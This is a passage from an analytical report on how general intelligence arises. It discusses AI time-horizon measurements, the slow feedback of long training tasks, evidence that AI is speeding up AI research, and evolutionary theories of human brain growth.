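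METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them. Ord notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so time horizons may have grown fastest on them. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

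The November update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern could come from either a narrow system or a general one that has practised programming far more than judgement.

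### The problem of slow feedback

Long projects may reward generality strongly and still be a poor way to train it. Suppose a developer can run a million hours of agent work at human speed. The table compares what the developer gets from those hours when it marks each attempt once, at the end, and trains on groups of eight attempts. With GRPO, only groups that contain both successes and failures are useful.

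| | One-hour tasks | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked attempts | 1,000,000 | about 6,000 |
| Groups of eight | 125,000 | about 750 |
| Useful groups, if 1 attempt in 10 succeeds | about 71,000 | about 430 |
| Useful groups, if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds | about 9,700 | about 58 |

Long tasks also limit how often a developer can train on new results. An agent working at human speed without rest needs about a week to do a month of human work, so a developer who trains on the results of one round before starting the next gets 52 rounds a year, compared with 8,760 for one-hour tasks. More computers allow more attempts in each round but not more rounds. METR says that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which shortens programming tasks but not the wait for a clinical trial or a customer's decision.

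It is also hard to tell which actions helped a project succeed. Suppose one good decision early in a project raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. To detect this difference with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 20,000 attempts with the decision and 20,000 without it. That is 40,000 hours of work if each attempt takes an hour, and 6.7 million hours, or more than 3,000 work years, if each takes a month.

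Developers can reward progress during a project, but if people or another model judge that progress, training can reward only what those judges recognize as progress. A network could instead learn to predict the final result, as AlphaZero's does during a game, but it would have to learn from the same few finished projects.

The easiest remedy is to train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over. This should work for habits such as testing one's own code, since better single steps make long chains of steps succeed more often. It works less well for decisions whose consequences appear only weeks later. For example, a programmer who never has to maintain old code gets no practice at making code easy to maintain. Models can complete increasingly long tasks, which shows that developers have got around some of the problem, at least for software, but they may not have done so by training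 models on the results of month-long projects.

### A task whose product is a better optimiser

AI research differs from the other candidate tasks because its products include better training methods, data and networks. A system that succeeds at it could help build a stronger AI researcher, which could then improve the methods again, a process called recursive self-improvement. People decide how much optimisation pressure to apply when they train a system on chess or text, but in AI research the system's own success could increase that pressure.

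Progress can keep speeding up only if AI systems do the work that limits its pace. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

Each advance must also not be too much harder than the one before. Suppose each advance doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months. If each requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and the total for any number of advances stays below 48 months. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

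### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Much of the evidence comes from companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In September, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a published assessment of its Claude Opus 5.5 model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

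METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

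METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but found AI's share very hard to estimate. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly because the published report leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

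The estimate also depends on the method of analysis and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but that METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, which would limit how much the research speeds up.

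Faster AI research would become a self-sustaining loop only if the speed-up kept growing as the models improved. Good assistants could instead double the speed of research once, after which progress might continue steadily at the new speed. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent such a loop over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

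OpenAI has published more detail about what its agents do, again from its own measurements. In September, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) claimed that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments than before, though OpenAI acknowledged that they also had much more computing power.

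OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models.

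These figures suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours for OpenAI's everyday research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, far below what benchmarks imply. He argues that tasks a program can grade are much tidier than real work. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

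People still supply most of the judgement in AI research. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to an article on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed a few solutions with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at choosing ideas but doubted he would be for long.

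The evidence supports a real but uncertain speed-up, mainly in the parts of research that people can specify and check. Choosing what to work on is the hardest part to train, because it may take months to find out that a research direction is bad.

### Would an AI researcher have to be general?

Most AI research consists of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers. A change to the training code can produce a measurable result within hours, so a developer could reward good results much as AlphaZero's training rewarded wins. A specialist trained this way might find faster training methods without knowing any history or biology. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz treats AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks as different milestones.

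AI research involves many kinds of work, which OpenAI classifies into deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building software and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. Someone who wants a model to be good at medicine also has to choose medical training data and recognise a bad diagnosis, or find somebody else who can. A narrow system could leave the parts it can't do to people or other specialised systems, but their speed and judgement would then limit the research. The more of the process a developer wants to automate, the stronger the incentive to build a general system.

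Today's AI research agents are general language models, which shows that general systems can do part of the work, but not that the work requires them. A narrow automated researcher could also build a general system. Gradient descent has no understanding, but it produced language models when people applied it to text. A narrow researcher could be a far better optimiser than gradient descent and produce far more capable systems in the same way.

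An AI system that does AI research would still need a task to train new systems on. If it scored them by predictive loss, it would search for better predictors of text. If it scored them on programming and mathematics benchmarks, it might produce systems that excel at those subjects but have poor judgement elsewhere. Automating AI research could greatly increase the optimisation pressure, but a developer would still have to find a score that keeps rising with general ability, even above human level.

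## The pressures that produced human intelligence

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence. It favors genes whose carriers leave more surviving descendants than others do, whether or not those genes increase intelligence. Bacteria, grasses and ants all do well by this measure without general intelligence. Yet in the human line, brain size tripled in about four million years.

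The larger brain needed a lot of energy. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*). The share is about 52% in infants and reaches about 66% in childhood. A child who managed equally well with a smaller brain could have used the saved energy to grow faster or fight disease, so something in our ancestors' lives must have made the extra ability worth the energy.

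Researchers have three main accounts of the pressure that produced human intelligence. In the ecological account, it was the difficulty of getting food. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times, nuts have shells, and a change of climate can make old methods useless. In the social account, it was other members of the group, who compete, deceive and form alliances. Whenever some of them become more cunning, the rest face a harder problem, as in an autocurriculum. In the cultural account, it was the knowledge that other people already had, which benefits good learners more as it grows. Nobody could work out alone how to make a good spear, remove the poison from a root and treat a wound, but a child who learns well from others can acquire all three skills.

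### Fruit, leaves and group size

The social account had strong support in the 1990s. In 1992, Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is involved in learning and memory.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, repeated the comparison with many more species and a newer family tree. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Primates that eat fruit have larger brains than those that eat leaves. DeCasien gives two possible reasons in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. Fruit is harder to find and to extract, so eating it may favor intelligence. It also contains more energy, so it may only make a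 large brain easier to sustain, without making intelligence more useful.

Grabowski and colleagues then found that both diet and social life matter. Most earlier studies used a method that assumes brains adapt immediately when a species changes its way of life, but theirs, applied to 128 species, allows for a delay. Brains became relatively smaller in lineages that switched to leaves, perhaps because leaf-eaters need a large gut that uses a lot of energy. They became larger in some lineages that moved to more complex mating systems. Group size had a slightly negative effect. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size didn't explain.

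Results from other animals mostly favour the ecological account. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) compared 1,886 bird species. How a species forages had a clear effect on brain size, while the social effects they found were the opposite of what the social account predicts. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) linked brain size in carnivores mainly to home range size.

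The pressures that mattered most may also differ between parts of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* compares primates by how far they travel each day, a measure of how hard foraging is, and by population density, a measure of social difficulty. The two mattered about equally for the size of one region at the front of the brain, but distance mattered much more for the size of the whole brain.

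*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains a basic weakness in all these comparisons. If species that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, group life may have caused the brains to grow, or brains that grew for another reason may have allowed animals to live in larger groups. The cause of human brain growth may also have been unique to humans, in which case no comparison of other species would reveal it.

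### A model of growing brains

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify causes by simulating brain and body growth. In their model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain uses more energy but holds more skills for getting food. Selection favours whichever division of energy at each age leaves the most offspring.

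She gets her food by meeting four kinds of challenge. The researchers varied the proportions of these challenges and looked for the mixture that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

| Challenge | Share in the best match | Effect of facing more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% | Larger brains |
| With a partner against nature | 30% | Smaller brains, because each can rely on the other's skills |
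| Alone against another person | about 0% | Bodies too small for a human, and sometimes no brain growth at all |
| With a partner against another pair | 10% | Usually smaller brains, with bodies shrinking even more |

The percentages are shares of the challenges people faced, not of how much each kind of challenge contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting case, ecological challenges made brains grow, while the social challenges, which made up 40% of the total, kept them from growing larger.

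Arms races did not sustain large brains in this model because any advantage was temporary. If two rivals both become cleverer, neither gets more food than before, but both have brains that need more energy. Eventually a female did better by having a smaller brain and reproducing early. Nature, unlike a rival, does not get cleverer in response, as McElreath (2018) notes in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, so skill at foraging keeps its value. Self-play avoids the problem with arms races because using more electricity doesn't lower a network's score.

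The model produced human-sized brains only if the returns to learning diminished slowly, so that people who already had many skills could still get noticeably more food by learning another. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since a group's shared knowledge gives skilled people more to learn. McElreath considers this speculative because the model contains no culture. He also notes that some of the model's predictions are sensitive to details, such as how skill affects reproduction.

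The model predicts an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the 1.31 kg of real women. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the mixture of challenges to fit adult brain and body size, adjusting three shares to match two numbers. The model also gets the lengths of childhood and adolescence roughly right, but this too is weaker evidence because they set several other values by hand to fit data on growth.

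Fossils provide a more independent test. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found that the simulated path to modern humans agreed fairly well with the fossil record. But the simulated Neanderthals reached their final brain size too early, and the simulated brains of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, fluctuated implausibly between 400 and almost 1,000 grams.

### Selection for offspring and selection for brains

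A later version of the model seems to undermine the idea that evolution favoured intelligence at all. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, tracked the simulated populations as they evolved and found no direct selection for brain size or skill, only for the number of mature egg-bearing follicles, which determined fertility. Brains grew because genes that produced larger brains also tended to produce more follicles later in life. When he removed that genetic link from the equations, brain size stopped evolving.

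This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Survival is the same for everyone and fertility depends only on follicles, so only follicles can be under direct selection. Two women with equal fertility get equal scores even if one is much cleverer. But cleverness can still increase fertility, because a skilled woman has more energy to spend on reproduction, so the task still selected indirectly for larger brains. Similarly, AlphaZero came to understand pawns because this helped it win games, although its training gave no separate reward for that understanding.

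More importantly, natural selection rewarded offspring in every case. González-Forero obtained the brain and body sizes of seven species, from *Australopithecus afarensis* to modern humans, by changing how individuals got their food and how much they gained from learning. Knowing that selection rewards offspring therefore tells us very little about what it will produce, because that depends on the conditions in which animals have to reproduce.

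### When cooperation rewards cleverness

Social life can select for intelligence when the fitness penalty for being intelligent is small enough. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved small neural networks that played cooperation games against one another. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1.

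Each population had 50 networks and evolved for 50,000 generations. A network's fitness was its average score per round, minus a penalty for every node it used to calculate or remember. The strategies that evolved included tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and more forgiving versions that retaliate only after several defections.

Selection for larger networks was strongest while a population was moving from defection to cooperation, because a network then needed to recognise and reward cooperators without letting defectors exploit it. Once nearly everyone cooperated, this ability no longer gave an advantage. Among cooperators, a network that plays tit-for-tat and a simpler one that always cooperates both get 6 points a round, but the simpler one has a smaller penalty. As the simple cooperators spread, defectors could invade and get 7 points a round from them, and the cycle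 began again.

In the snowdrift game, where partners share the benefits of cooperating, McNally and colleagues found that selection for intelligence was closer to a runaway process, because it grew stronger as more of the population used intelligent strategies.

This conflicts less with the 2018 model than it might seem to, because McNally and colleagues applied a fixed penalty for each node, while González-Forero and Gardner made the brain compete with the rest of the body for energy. Whether an arms race continues probably depends on how quickly the penalty for a larger brain rises. The networks are also weak evidence about generality, since they had at most 20 nodes of this kind and played a single game, so even the most sophisticated was a specialist.

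### General intelligence or a talent for learning from others

The cultural account suggests that humans may not be born with much better general abilities than other apes. In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave children and apes the same set of tests. The tests took five hours, and the subjects were 105 toddlers of about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (Los Angeles Times, *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*). The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, such as space and quantity, but the children did better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone.

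If general intelligence were the main difference between humans and apes, we would expect the children to do better than the apes on both the physical and the social tests. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have a special set of social skills, which let them acquire everything else from their culture. But the children were toddlers, far from their adult ability, while many of the apes were fully grown, so a human advantage in physical reasoning might appear later, with or without culture. The testers were also human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children.

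Social pressure can produce narrow skills in other primates. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. If the need to outwit companions selects only for the skills to do so, social pressure does not explain how humans became able to do physics.

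Learning from others could be different because there is so much to learn. A child's elders might teach tracking, weaving, medicine and law, and a separate instinct for each wouldn't help the child learn something the group had just invented. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how culture could drive brain growth. Culture provides the variety of tasks that the capacity argument requires, and keeps adding to it. But it can't explain the first steps toward human intelligence, since early learners had little worth copying.

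In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in animals. Individual rodents and primates that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. This is consistent with a general ability, though Burkart and her colleagues say that needs further testing. Differences in health or boldness could also produce the pattern. They found most support for the cultural account, in which animals learn many of their skills with help from others as they grow.

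### What happened when people did the selecting

In breeding experiments, researchers choose which score to select for. In the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon began counting the wrong turns rats made in a maze with food at the end. He bred the best rats with one another and the worst with one another. After several generations, nearly all the "maze-bright" rats made fewer errors than nearly all the "maze-dull" ones.

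If the maze had selected for general ability, the bright rats should have been better at other tasks too. Lloyd Searle checked this in 1949 by giving both lines a wide range of tests. The bright rats were better at some, but the dull ones did equally well or better at others, including some mazes where the motive was to escape from water. The bright rats were also more strongly driven by food, and the dull ones seemed more afraid of parts of the apparatus.

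A rat could score well in Tryon's experiment because it understood mazes or because it was hungry and calm. Selection changed the rats' motivation, apparently because that was among the easiest ways to improve their scores. This is good evidence that a test which seems to require intelligence may select for something else, but it is weaker evidence about varied tasks, because Tryon used only one maze.

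In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported selectively breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size, producing a difference of about 9% in two generations. Large-brained females did better at a learning task that required telling different numbers of symbols apart, but one task does not show that the fish became more intelligent in general. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Selection could enlarge brains quickly, but in the wild the loss of offspring would be a disadvantage.

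### What our own existence can tell us

Human evolution proves that general intelligence can evolve, but not that it does so often. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose life exists on 10²² planets. Human-level intelligence would appear on 10¹⁹ of them if it evolves on one in 1,000, and on 100 of them if it evolves on one in 10²⁰. In both cases, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so we can't tell which rate is right from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

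Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a person should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This reasoning would strongly favour the theory that intelligence evolves easily, which has 10¹⁷ times as many inhabited planets. But it would also favour almost any other theory that fills the universe with people, even before anyone had made astronomical observations. Our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily only for those who accept this reasoning.

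When intelligence evolved on Earth is only limited evidence of how improbable it was. Suppose intelligence depended on one lucky event, which had to happen while the planet was still habitable. If the event takes ten times the habitable period on average, then on the planets where it happens in time, it happens on average 49% of the way through that period. If it takes a million times the period, the average is 50%.

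Other clever animals are better evidence, because we could exist whether or not they had evolved. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and octopuses solve puzzles such as opening jars. Our last common ancestor with crows lived more than 300 million years ago and our last with octopuses more than 500 million, long before any of these lineages had anything like a modern brain. Considerable problem-solving ability has therefore evolved several times. It doesn't seem to require a rich social life or culture, since most octopuses live alone and die within a few years.

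But these animals are evidence only about the steps they have taken. None of them accumulates knowledge over generations or learns anything like the range of skills that humans do. If the step from a clever animal to a human were extremely improbable, we would expect to see many clever species and only one human one, as we do. Ngo adds that elephants' failure to develop human-level intelligence is not much evidence of difficulty either, because whichever species developed it first would find that the others had not.

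To avoid relying on what happened to evolve, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which every animal species has as many neurons as humans have, with no increase in weight or energy use. Their bodies stay the same, and their brains evolve for 100 million years without human contact. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should develop it.

Ngo expected that most would not. They would become better at what they already do, but many are too solitary to need language, and others lack hands or any other good way to use tools. Some might become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would help them little. Humans had an unusual combination of advantages, including agile fingers, flexible voices, long childhoods and cooked food, and we don't know how many were necessary.

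Nobody can run this experiment, and Ngo's expectation is a judgement. He also noted that even the imagined result could mislead us about AI, because animals share features that may have helped all of them. One is a small genome. The three billion or so letters of human DNA hold about six billion bits, too few to specify even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to supply ways of growing and learning instead of a finished list of responses. This limit may favour general solutions, as the capacity argument predicts, but it can't be enough by itself to produce human intelligence, because a mouse's genome is about the same size.

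### Why evolution stopped at human level

Energy is the most obvious limit. If a brain's energy use grew in proportion to its size, doubling the size of an adult's brain would raise the resting body's energy needs by about 20%. For a child at the age when the brain uses 66% of the resting body's energy, it would raise them by about two thirds. Birth may be another limit, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, although some researchers think mothers run short of energy for the pregnancy before the head gets too big. Both limits come from the physical demands of a biological brain and don't show that greater ability would have been useless.

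The rewards for greater ability may have fallen too. Predicting where a herd would be the next day helped Stone Age people eat better, but being able to prove theorems didn't help them have more children. Culture also reduces the personal benefit of invention. If one hunter designs a better trap and everyone in the camp copies it, even those who could never have designed it eat better. This resembles the effect of cooperation in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Such copying could leave strong selection for learning from others and much weaker selection for having new ideas.

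In González-Forero's 2024 simulations, evolution stopped for a different reason. More fertility would always have raised the score, but the population ran out of genetic variation that could increase fertility. Evolution could no longer improve by small steps, though it had not reached what this report calls the task's ceiling.

Finally, evolution may have had too little time to make humans more intelligent. To illustrate the pace of his simulations, González-Forero supposes that a new mutation takes 500 generations to spread through a population. At 23 years per generation, that is 11,500 years, roughly the time since farming began. People went from growing the first crops to building computers in the time selection could complete one such change. Humans may therefore be near the lowest level of intelligence at which a species can start building a technological civilisation, since the first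 species to reach that level would build one before it had time to evolve much further.
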